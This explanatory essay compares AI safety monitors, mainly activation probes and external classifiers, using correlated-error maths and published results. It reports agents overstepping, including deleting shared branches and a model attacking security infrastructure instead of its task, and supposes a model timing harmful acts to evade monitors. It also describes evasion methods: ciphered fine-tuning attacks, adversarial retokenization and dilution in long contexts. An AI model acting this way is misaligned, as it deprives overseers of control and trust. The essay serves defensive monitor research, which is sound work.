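# Should safety monitors perceive inputs the same way as the model they watch?

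## What a safety monitor sees and how it can miss a failure

A safety monitor checks what an AI model reads, writes or does, and raises an alarm or blocks the action when it finds something harmful. It may be another language model, a small statistical classifier, a set of fixed rules or a person. Developers add monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work.

A monitor has to understand an input much as the model does. If a user writes a request in a cipher that the model can read but the monitor can't, the monitor evaluates gibberish while the model acts on the request. But a monitor that understands every input exactly as the model does may be fooled by the same inputs, so designers have to choose how similar the two should be.

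### A chatbot filter and a payment check

A common safety monitor is a filter that reads a user's request and returns a verdict before the chatbot answers. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI on its own filters, the system may then allow, block, log, reroute or escalate the request. A filter can catch openly harmful requests easily, but has more trouble distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same vocabulary, such as a question about malware from a criminal and the same question from a security team.

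A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets pass, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The smaller HaloGuard filter misses 9.5% of harmful requests on average over seven benchmarks and flags 4.3% of harmless ones. For a monitor that follows a conversation live, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any step when the whole sequence is safe. A long harmless conversation therefore gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm.

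HaloGuard is an external classifier, a separate model that reads the text for itself. The main alternative works inside the monitored model. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers and recomputes that list layer by layer. These numbers, the activations, are the model's representation of the input. An activation probe is a small classifier that developers train on them. In the simplest version they average the activations over all tokens into one vector h, and the probe computes

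score = σ(w·h + b),

where w is a learned weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A score above a chosen threshold counts as an alarm.

Probes need little extra computation because they reuse representations the model has already computed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that filtering one Claude model with a smaller one adds about 25% to the computation required. Their probes added almost none and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. However, they didn't test attacks aimed directly at the probes, which matters because the probes rely on the internal representations of the model under attack.

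Neither design was more accurate on every test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same model prompted to act as a classifier. On short requests for help with cyberattacks, the chosen probe and the prompted model both missed 8.6%. On harmless security questions that resemble attacks, the probe raised false alarms 6.7% of the time and the prompted model 14.1%. But when the attack emerged over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26% and the prompted model 14%. Google now runs misuse probes in Gemini.

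An agent, a model that takes actions as well as answering, needs a different kind of check. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, describes an agent that proposes to pay a supplier's invoice. Before the payment goes out, each monitor compares the payee, account, amount and reference with a record and votes to approve or reject. If a fraudster has forged the invoice e-mail to show a different bank account, and three strong models all check the payment against that e-mail, all three approve it, so the company in effect has only one monitor. If instead one monitor reads the e-mail, another reads the vendor record in the company's accounts and a third reads the supplier's own portal, the forgery fools only the first. Zanolini calls each independent record of this kind a "source".

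Payment monitors can also fail by blocking correct payments. The agent attaches a free-text justification to each payment, and an attacker may use this text to plant a false notice that the vendor is under investigation. A monitor that accepts this notice as true then refuses a correct payment, whichever source it reads.

### Five stages at which two systems can differ

Perceiving an input has at least five stages: the evidence that reaches the system, the encoding of that evidence, the internal representation, the meaning the system decodes, and the verdict. Two systems can match at four of these stages and differ at the fifth.

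Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own prose or the results its tools return. The agent sees all of these. This restriction protects the classifier from hostile text in a file or web page, but if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Google's Chrome browser goes further, using a critic model that vets each action from a description of the action alone, without the web page that prompted it.

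Two systems may encode the same evidence differently. Converting text to tokens or images to a grid of pixels can lose material. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, examined a guard that combines a language model, which processes the whole text, with a small sentence encoder, which stops after 256 tokens. One of the guard's tasks was to check whether an answer agreed with a passage that came first in the input. In inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, the question began beyond the encoder's limit in 61% of cases by one model's token count and 66% by another's. In longer inputs it always did. In all these cases, the encoder never received the answer it was supposed to check.

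Images raise the same problem. Some of the models in *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), such as LLaVA-1.5, shrink every image to 336 or 224 pixels, while Llama-3.2 cuts it into as many as four tiles of 560 pixels. Blurring the full-size picture barely changed the behaviour of the models that shrink it, but applying the same blur after shrinking changed it a great deal. Shrinking had already removed the fine detail, a loss that *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) identifies as a major cause of errors in such models. A monitor that shrinks images and a model that tiles them may therefore receive substantially different versions of the same picture.

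A monitor can also miss a failure because its representation of the text leaves out the relevant information. Ronchetti's guard shows this on short inputs, where the encoder cut nothing off. Researchers often score a detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On short passages with answers to verify, the language model's activations scored above 0.99, while the sentence encoder scored about 0.52 on the same text. The encoder's numbers capture the topic of a passage, and a wrong answer has the same topic as a right one.

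A monitor can also miss unsafe text that it receives intact, because the input is long. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid short unsafe texts in harmless encyclopedia articles and ran 15 guard configurations on them. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, average detection fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the same space with copies of the unsafe text, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution by harmless text caused most of the drop. In the six guards whose internals they examined, the share of attention going to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five.

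At the stage of meaning, one system may decode a message that another cannot. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes guardrails that fail to recognise a harmful request in a cipher or other encoding, although the model they protect can still interpret it. Systems can also interpret plain English differently. When a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", the agent took this to include the copies on the shared server and tried to delete them. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode interprets requests more strictly and does not treat a vague one as authorising a mass deletion.

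Differences can also arise at the last stage, the verdict. Qwen3Guard, an open guard model, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the operator decides how to treat the middle group. Chen and colleagues found that if "controversial" counts as unsafe, the 8-billion-parameter version catches 87.9% of short unsafe texts and wrongly flags about 15% of safe ones. If it counts as safe, the figures are 56.5% and about 4%. The two settings differ only in the final label. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier made a subtler error of judgement. It recognised the dangerous command but treated an earlier remark by the user as consent to it.

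A later stage cannot repair a failure at an earlier one. If truncation removes the answer, for example, changing the threshold cannot recover it. The stages also explain why probes and external classifiers fail differently. A probe inherits the model's evidence, encoding and representation, including any flaws, and adds only its own readout and verdict. An external classifier can differ from the model at all five stages.

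### The conditional miss rate

A reading gap is a difference between the message the monitor extracts from an input and the message the monitored model extracts. It can arise at any stage before the verdict. The ciphered request exploits this kind of gap. A shared failure occurs when the same input or flaw defeats both the model and the monitor, or several monitors at once. The forged invoice causes a shared failure because the account number is false, even though the model and the monitor both read it correctly.

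A model can do harm without the monitor flagging it. The relevant measure is therefore the conditional miss rate, the share of the model's harmful failures that the monitor does not flag. Benchmarks usually report a different miss rate, which counts all harmful requests, including the many that the model would have refused anyway.

Let g be the share of the model's failures in which a reading gap exists. Let m₁ be the monitor's miss rate on those failures and m₂ its miss rate on the rest. Then

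conditional miss rate = g·m₁ + (1 − g)·m₂.

Making the monitor more like the model shrinks g, but it may also raise m₂, because a monitor that reads inputs the way the model does is more likely to make the same judgments. A gap can also protect the monitor. For example, an agent may read a file containing instructions to post a company's passwords to an outside address. The auto mode classifier never sees the file, so the instructions can't influence it, and it can still block the post because the user didn't ask for it.

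Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests. The model complies with 2% of them, and the monitor overlooks 10%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the monitor overlooks 20 of the 200 requests the model complies with, a conditional miss rate of 10%. Those 20 requests, or 0.2% of the total, get through.

Suppose instead that the errors tend to fall on the same requests. Write p for the model's failure rate, q for the monitor's miss rate and r for the correlation between the two errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive the joint rate from the definition of covariance. Code each error as 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not. The covariance is then the joint failure rate minus pq, and it also equals r times the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Hence

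joint failure rate = pq + r·√(p(1−p)·q(1−q)).

With p = 0.02 and q = 0.10, the square root is 0.042. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.0126 to the 0.002 expected under independence, so 1.46% of all requests get through. Out of 10,000 requests, that is 146 instead of 20.

| Correlation r | Requests that get through, of 10,000 | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 62 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 104 | 52% |
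| 0.3 | 146 | 73% |
| 0.43 (the maximum) | 200 | 100% |

The correlation can't exceed 0.43 because the model fails on 2% of requests and the monitor errs on 10%, so their errors can't fully coincide. At 0.43, the monitor misses all of the model's failures. A given correlation also raises the conditional miss rate more when the model fails rarely. If the model complied with 10% of the requests instead of 2%, r = 0.3 would give a conditional miss rate of 37%.

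The example's correlation of 0.3 is a plausible assumption. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, using 15 open models and five datasets. Average correlations ranged from about 0.25 for the models' written answers to 0.42 for one type of probe on pairs of models from the same family. Both models in each pair had the same job, so the study did not measure how a chatbot's failures correlate with those of a filter, which has a different job.

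Measurements of how often two systems make errors on the same cases vary widely. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents sorted the same 82,332 cases, and each was wrong about 19% to 20% of the time. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.61, and when one agent was wrong, the other was also wrong about 69% of the time.

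Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports contrary evidence. The company inserted one dangerous command into the approval prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers approved 910 of these commands, and auto mode would have allowed 116. The published counts imply that 110 got past both, compared with about 100 if their errors were independent. Auto mode's classifier therefore missed 12% of the commands that people approved, barely more than the 11% it missed overall. People who approve prompts out of habit probably fail for reasons largely unrelated to the command's content, which would explain why their errors are nearly independent of the classifier's.

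Correlation can matter more than accuracy. In the chatbot example, a monitor with independent errors could overlook 70% of harmful requests and still let through only 140, six fewer than the far more accurate monitor with a correlation of 0.3. The less accurate monitor would score very poorly on any benchmark. This result holds only if nobody can target the requests that the monitor overlooks.

### Who or what causes the failure

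The simplest threat is an honest mistake, where nobody intends harm. An agent might delete a shared resource that it mistook for its own, or do more than the user wanted in an effort to be useful. These errors arise in ordinary use, so rates and correlations measured there apply to them, and the formula holds roughly as it stands. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which its agent had overstepped. The full system missed 17% of them and raised false alarms on 0.4% of ordinary actions. Because all 52 cases were the agent's own failures, the 17% is close to a true conditional miss rate, though the sample is very small.

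Outside attackers choose their inputs. They may be users who want forbidden help, or third parties who plant instructions in a web page for an agent to find. Even an attacker who doesn't know what the monitor overlooks can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each new request has a 0.2% chance of passing both model and monitor, about 350 requests give an even chance that at least one succeeds. At 1.46%, fewer than 50 are enough. An attacker who learns what the monitor overlooks can send only requests of that kind, so the monitor that overlooks 70% of harmful requests would give no protection against that attacker. An average correlation from ordinary traffic is a poor measure of this threat, because the attacker needs only one kind of input that defeats both systems.

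The remaining threat is a model that acts against its overseers. Such a model writes much of what the monitor reads and may know how the monitor works. It could save its harmful actions for moments when it expects the monitor to miss them. The correlation between the model's failures and the monitor's misses would then result from the model's choices rather than from how their errors happen to overlap. Anthropic's auto mode hides the agent's prose from the classifier partly to prevent the agent from persuading it. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it reported that it had not seen agents pursue their own goals in practice.

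Later evidence strengthens this worry. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate dangers, each with its own safeguards. In tests modelled on an incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs instead of solving its assigned task. The newer Astra never did this in the tests. A monitor has to catch both a model that cheats on a hard task and one that plots against its overseers, though these are different failures.

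### Three views of what a monitor should be

One view is that a monitor should read inputs as the model does, ideally from the model's own activations, so that no message can reach the model and bypass the monitor. A rival view is that the monitor's errors should above all be independent of the model's, because one system can catch another's mistakes only if it does not make the same ones. Ensembles, which are groups of models that combine their outputs, rely on the same principle. There is also a case for a trusted monitor, one too weak or too well understood to be working against its overseers, even if it can interpret less of what the model reads.

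## The case for a monitor that reads inputs as the model does

The argument for shared reading runs as follows:

1. Whether a text is dangerous depends on what its reader can extract from it.
2. For an input, the reader that matters is the monitored model, because the model will act on it.
3. So a monitor that extracts something else from the input judges the wrong message.

Weapon instructions in Hungarian are harmless when given to a model that knows only English, but a model that also knows Hungarian can use them. A monitor that considers only the text, and not which model will receive it, can't tell these cases apart.

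Information theory offers an exact version of the first premise. Claude Shannon's classic measure counts the information in a message whether or not anyone can get it out, so encrypting a text need not reduce it. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the reader. Let Y be the fact a reader wants to know (here, whether a request is harmful), Z the message, and V a set of possible readers with limited abilities. Write H(Y) for the lowest average prediction error that any reader in V can achieve without the message, and H(Y | Z) for the lowest with it. The usable information is the improvement:

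I(Z → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, extended this to other measures of success, such as accuracy. They give the example of a message in French, which can be full of information but contain none that someone who reads only English can use. To detect hidden messages in a model's reasoning, they measure how much more information a reader with the code can use than a trusted reader without it.

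The same subtraction can measure a reading gap. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Suppose also that the best reader with the model's command of a language would classify 95% of requests correctly, and the best reader with the monitor's command would classify 59% correctly. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 45 points of usable information for the model and 9 for the monitor. This means 80% of the information the model can use is unusable to the monitor (1 − 9/45).

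The argument has two limits. First, its second premise covers only inputs. A monitor of outputs should interpret an answer as the person receiving it would, and an agent's command as the computer executing it would, even if the model would interpret them differently. Second, the third step has an exception, because a monitor can block whatever it fails to understand. This stops harmful messages the monitor can't read, but it also blocks harmless ones.

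### An experiment with encoded requests

In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) deliberately created gaps between what a model and its monitor could read, then compared how well different monitors handled them. They studied fine-tuning services, which let an AI company's customers train its models further on their own data. A malicious customer can use such a service to teach a model an encoding and then send harmful requests in it. The model answers these encoded requests even though it still refuses the same requests in plain English.

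The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Seven copies each learned a different encoding and learned to answer harmful requests written in it. Other copies learned legitimate tasks, such as answering general questions or predicting what a protein does. Three monitors then judged the requests:

- A separate frontier model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, judged the text. Its instructions told it to watch for encoded messages and gave examples.
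- The fine-tuned model judged its own input, under similar instructions.
- A linear probe classified the fine-tuned model's activations, taken from one middle layer at the last token.

The researchers also ran OpenAI's moderation service, a standard content filter, for comparison.

They trained the probe on activations from many fine-tuned copies at once, including copies that had learned four of the seven encodings, and kept the other three encodings for testing. Two of these three resembled encodings from the training set, and one belonged to an unfamiliar family. Two of the seven encodings produce text that looks innocuous, while the other five produce text that looks scrambled. The table gives the share of harmful encoded requests that each monitor caught.

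| Encoding | Moderation service | Separate frontier model | Model judging its own input | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocuous-looking, in the probe's training | 0% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Innocuous-looking, new to the probe | 0.2% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Three scrambled, in the probe's training | 0% | 100% | 99.7–99.9% | 100% |
| Two scrambled, new to the probe | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% and 99.5% |

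The frontier model's perfect scores on scrambled text are an example of the exception above. The model had instructions to reject encrypted messages, so it only had to notice that the text was encoded. When the encoded text looked ordinary, it missed 54% of harmful requests in one encoding and 19% in the other. The probe caught nearly everything, including 99.5% in the unfamiliar family.

False alarm rates are harder to establish because the published accuracy scores for the copies with legitimate tasks combine harmless requests with harmful ones in plain English, and so count false alarms and misses together. On these copies, the probe scored between 99.6% and 100%, the self-judging model between 86.0% and 99.9%, and the frontier model between 83.0% and 99.7%. Youstra and colleagues describe the probe's false alarm rate as low to moderate and report that the probe beat the other monitors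 on both false alarms and detection at every setting they compared.

A more serious weakness in the design is that every encoded request in the test was harmful, so a monitor that flagged all encoded text would have scored perfectly. The probe may have partly learned to do this.

### Shared reading without shared judgement

The three monitors differ in whose reading they use and in who controls the verdict.

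| Monitor | Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Separate frontier model | Its own | Outside the attacker's control |
| Model judging its own input | The monitored model's | From the model the attacker trained |
| Probe | The monitored model's | From weights the defender trained |

The benefit of being able to read the input is clearest in the comparison between Claude, the frontier model, and the fine-tuned Llama, the self-judging model. Both worked from instructions alone, and Claude was probably the stronger model in general. But on the two innocuous-looking encodings, Llama caught 87% and 89% of harmful requests, compared with 46% and 81% for Claude, because Llama had learned to decode them.

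The probe and the self-judging model, by contrast, both rely on the model's own reading of the input, but they judge it differently. On the same two encodings, the self-judging model missed 12.6% and 11.5% of harmful requests, while the probe missed none and 0.7%. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the researchers had trained the probe to classify encoded requests, while the self-judging model had learned only to answer them. The probe also has a security advantage. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning data could teach the model to call harmful inputs safe, but this would not change the probe's weights.

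The self-judging models had been fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, but when prompted to assess such requests, they still labelled at least 87% of them unsafe. The fine-tuning had changed how the models responded to harmful requests far more than it had changed their ability to recognise them. A monitor can therefore use a compromised model's understanding of a request without adopting its decision to comply.

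*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that the first experiment lacked. The researchers trained probes to detect harmful requests, mainly about chemical and biological weapons, and tested them on text in five encodings that the underlying model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had not learned. The probes ranked a harmful case above a harmless one only about 60% of the time, little better than guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to understand the encodings, without changing the probes. Scores rose to as much as 98.85%, close to the 99.90% achieved on plain text.

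The text was encoded both before and after fine-tuning, so the encoding alone can't explain the rise in the probe's score. Fine-tuning changed the model's ability to read the text. The probe's poor score beforehand is also less worrying than it looks, because a model that can't understand a request can't carry it out. The probe started working on encoded text at about the point when the model became dangerous. An external classifier has no such link to the model, so its developers would have to discover the new encoding for themselves.

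The two experiments gave different results on how much preparation a probe needs. Youstra and colleagues found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new encodings, and that adding one family of encodings to its training data helped a lot. The probe that He and colleagues attached was built for the original model and needed no retraining. It combines activations from all layers and many positions in the text, while the probe from Youstra and colleagues uses one layer and one position. This may explain the difference, but neither team tested it. A developer would be wise to include some encoded examples in the training data.

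### Gaps between languages

Reading gaps also arise without an attacker, when people write to a chatbot in languages that its filter handles badly. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested guard models and general-purpose models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu. They produced both safe and unsafe requests for each of several hundred local scenarios per language, so a system couldn't succeed by recognising the topic. They scored each system by F1, which combines missed harm and false alarms into a number up to 100%. Guessing would score about 50% on this balanced set.

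Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or lower. The best open general-purpose model, a version of Qwen adapted to African languages, scored 90.6% on the same task. If a company placed one of the weaker guards in front of such a model, the guard would perform close to chance on requests that the model could classify accurately. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while most of the other guards tended to flag harmless ones, which would block ordinary speakers of these languages.

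Many of the main models read these languages badly too. When Azime and colleagues had an AI judge rate the linguistic quality of answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 out of 100 in the African languages and 74.1 in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86.2 and 99.0, respectively. The weaker models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answers were garbled. A guard that can't read Wolof therefore leaves only a small gap when the main model is Llama 3.1 8B, but a wide one when it is GPT-5.6 Luna, as we would expect from the first premise. Upgrading the main model can also open a gap even if the guard stays the same.

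The same pattern appears with encodings. Youstra and colleagues found that small Llama models reasoned poorly in encoded text, but that larger ones came closer to reasoning as well as they did in plain text.

A larger guard model doesn't necessarily close the gap. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested whether five moderation systems in eleven languages could rank hateful statements that contain no slurs or insults above harmless statements that resemble hate. Two large guard models ranked them correctly 84% and 87% of the time in English, but both fell to 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi written in Latin letters. Individual native speakers who labelled the same statements had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless statements) of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

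The large version of Qwen3Guard averaged 81% on the other nine languages, up from 65% for the small version, but Arabic rose only from 55% to 59% and Hindi stayed at 54%. Training on a language didn't guarantee good results either, since PolyGuard, one of the two large guards, had trained on both Arabic and Hindi. The test was somewhat unfair to these guards because their developers built them to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety systems.

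The main models' safety training holds up better across languages than one might expect from the guards' scores. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, and were weakest against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covers 61 model configurations in ten languages and finds that 22 of them were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. A guard's weakness in Hausa does damage only when the main model also complies with a harmful request in Hausa, so the conditional miss rate has to be measured for each combination of guard, model and language.

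Narrowing the gap also takes fairly little compute. Azime and colleagues trained a guard with only 270 million parameters on their African-language data, and it performed competitively with models up to 30 times larger. Developers can train an external monitor to read the languages the model reads if they know which ones the monitor lacks. A probe uses the model's own representations of those languages, although it may still need training examples in them.

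### The same text in different tokens

Two systems can receive the same characters and still encode them differently. A language model normally splits text into tokens in one standard way, but many other splits are possible. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, changed how harmful prompts were split without changing any characters. Their main test model, the open OLMo-2-7B, gave no unsafe answers when the prompts were split the standard way. It gave unsafe answers on 22.8% of attempts with many extra random splits, and on 40% with splits chosen by an adversarial search.

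An external monitor would have the advantage if an attacker split a harmful request into tokens in a non-standard way that the model reads badly. A classifier that receives the characters and splits them in the standard way would process an ordinary harmful request, which it would have a good chance of catching. This is an exception to the argument for shared reading, but a narrow one, because the attack requires a model that accepts tokens directly. Users of an ordinary chatbot submit text, and the provider's software splits it into tokens.

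### How network monitors handled the same problem

This problem arose in network security long before it arose with language models. An intrusion detection system monitors traffic to the computers on a network for signs of attack. Different computers may reconstruct different messages from the same packets. Attackers exploited this by sending traffic that the monitor and the target would interpret differently.

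Defenders found two remedies. One was for the monitor to learn how each host interprets traffic. Active mapping, a technique from 2003, profiles the network and the rules each host uses to handle traffic. The monitor then uses the profile to interpret each packet as its destination would.

The other remedy was to rewrite ambiguous traffic in transit so that every computer further along interprets it identically. Watson, Smart and colleagues (2004) describe a "scrubber" that does this, and Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) worked on a similar device, a traffic normaliser. The normaliser sometimes sends additional packets of its own to determine whether a connection has closed, which adds traffic but doesn't alter the exchange between the two computers.

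Both remedies have counterparts for AI. A developer can do a simple form of mapping by copying the model's tokenizer, input length and image resizing into the monitor. Giving the monitor the full conversation would extend the same idea to evidence. Normalising means converting the input before either system receives it. A service that accepts only text and splits it into tokens in the standard way already uses normalising to prevent the retokenization attack. A provider could also shrink each picture once and pass the same version to both the model and the monitor, so that neither sees detail the other lacks.

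Normalising can discard useful detail. A user who wants help with the small print in a photograph needs the full-size picture, and a translation into English may lose what the user meant. Mapping is harder for a language model than for a host, whose rules depend on its software and change only when the software does. A language model's way of reading comes from training and can't be written down as a short list of rules. In the encoding experiments, one round of fine-tuning gave the model a new way of reading that no earlier profile would have included. A probe avoids this problem because it works from the model's current interpretation of the input.

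### The objection that misreadings are inherited

The main objection to shared reading is that the monitor will misread inputs in the same ways the model does. If an input disguises a harmful request so well that the model represents it as harmless, a probe on that representation won't detect the harm.

Wolf and colleagues trained a probe on OLMo's activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It correctly classified all 63 held-out harmful prompts in standard form, but its accuracy fell to 60.3% on random splits. On splits chosen by an adversarial search that targeted the model's behaviour, the probe failed along with the model. Its accuracy fell to 31.7%, which means it labelled about two thirds of the harmful prompts harmless.

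A monitor can read an input as the model does and still judge it differently, because reading and judging are separate stages. A network monitor can reconstruct a malicious message just as the target would without becoming infected, because it never runs the message. In language models, there is evidence that probes often misjudge inputs even when the information they need is present. In one study, He and colleagues noticed that existing probes raised false alarms when a few technical terms appeared in a harmless scientific conversation. They kept the model fixed and changed how the probe learned, requiring several passages to support an alarm instead of one suspicious word. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the new probe caught 35.55% more harmful cases, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes.

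Youstra and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless inputs, removed the pattern it relied on from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 or so probes still separated the inputs almost perfectly. Earlier research had suggested that a model's refusals depend on a single such pattern. If so, an input that suppresses the refusal pattern may leave many others for a monitor to use, giving it more room to judge independently of the model. Because all the encoded requests were harmful, some of these patterns may reflect the encoding rather than the harm.

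The retokenization results partly support the reply. Wolf and colleagues placed their probe at a point in the input where, according to earlier research, the model represents its inclination to refuse more than the harmfulness of the request, so the probe came close to copying the model's verdict. A second probe, which sorted harmful prompts into six topics, was right 76.2% of the time on standard prompts, 57.1% on random splits and 58.7% on adversarial splits. Always guessing the most common topic would have been right 35% of the time. The adversarial search therefore reduced the topic probe's accuracy no more than random splitting did, though it nearly halved the first probe's accuracy. When the researchers artificially restored the refusal pattern, the model refused 78.7% of the attacked prompts that it had previously answered unsafely.

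But the topic probe also lost 19 points to random splitting alone. That loss occurred in the reading itself, so fixing it requires improving the model rather than the verdict. Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo to respond to retokenized prompts as it did to the standard versions, which cut the attack's success rate from 40% to as little as 2%. The original probe, without retraining, then caught between 79% and 98% of the attacked prompts. The objection leaves out this advantage of shared reading, that repairing the model can also repair its monitor.

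In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no input filter running much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They conclude that a system's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence. Their proof applies to filters without access to the model's internals, and they acknowledge that the models it constructs are contrived. It doesn't rule out a probe, which uses little extra compute to judge a reading that the model has already computed.

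The reply is weakest against an attacker who knows about the probe. Neither Youstra and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested attackers who adapt their inputs to defeat it. He and colleagues warn that a capable attacker could surround a request with harmless material or craft text that weakens the probe's signal. Such an attacker could succeed by finding inputs that the model reads correctly but the probe scores as safe, which is one reason to pair a probe with a classifier outside the model.

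## The case for a monitor whose errors are independent of the model's

Adding an outside classifier to a probe helps only if the classifier catches some of the harm that the probe misses. Likewise, adding a monitor to a model helps only if the monitor catches some of the harm that the model misses, which is why proponents of the rival view prioritize independent errors.

Researchers worked out most of the relevant theory for other systems, such as groups of statistical models and duplicated safety software. Whether it applies to AI monitors depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, focus on protection systems with two separate channels, either of which can shut down an industrial plant on its own. Such a "one-out-of-two" system fails only when both channels fail on the same demand for a shutdown.

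A harmful request succeeds only if the model fails to refuse it and the monitor fails to block it. Several monitors work the same way if any one of them can block the request. If they vote instead, the system fails when most of them fail, and if their scores are averaged, it fails when the average falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The same monitors can therefore do well under one of these rules and badly under another.

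### Averaging scores

The simplest exact result concerns averages. Suppose m monitors each give a request a score qᵢ, the correct score is y, and the system uses the mean score q̄. Each monitor's error splits into two parts:

qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the monitors gives

average of (qᵢ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − q̄)² + (q̄ − y)² + 2(q̄ − y) × average of (qᵢ − q̄).

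The last term is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives the result of Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*:

(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)².

The ensemble's squared error is its members' average squared error minus the average squared distance of their scores from the mean score. Suppose three monitors score a harmful request 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, when the correct score is 1. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their mean score is 0.6, and their average squared distance from it is 0.06. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16.

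The spread can't be negative, so the mean never does worse than the average member, but it can do worse than the best one. In the example, the first monitor alone has an error of only 0.01. If it is the only one that can read the language of the request, averaging weakens a correct alarm. With a threshold of 0.7, the request would pass on the mean score, but a system that acts on any single alarm would block it.

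The theorem holds only for squared error and the arithmetic mean. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often wrongly cite the theorem as the reason all ensembles work.

### Why diversity is a trade-off

Wood and colleagues extended the result to other measures of error. Imagine training each member of an ensemble many times, on a fresh sample of data each time. The member's bias is the error of its central prediction over all these runs, and its variance is the scatter of its predictions around that centre. Diversity is the expected spread of the members around the ensemble's prediction. Then

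expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity,

where noise is the error that no model could avoid. The equation also covers cross-entropy, a common measure of error for classifiers that output probabilities. Each measure requires its own rule for combining the members. For cross-entropy, the rule is to multiply the members' probabilities, take the m-th root and rescale the results to add up to 1.

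Making the members disagree as much as possible does not necessarily reduce the panel's error. Diversity is subtracted in the formula for that error, but most changes that increase diversity also change the other terms. For example, a monitor that scored requests at random would constantly disagree with the rest of the panel, but it would add more error than its disagreement removed.

Wood and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off on images of handwritten digits by comparing an ensemble of small neural networks, with 20 hidden units each, with an ensemble of larger ones, with 100 each. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the larger networks had so much less bias and variance that their ensemble performed better. Greater diversity improves an ensemble without a drawback only when bias and variance stay fixed, as they did when the researchers added more decision trees of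 the same kind to an ensemble. The whole improvement then came from diversity.

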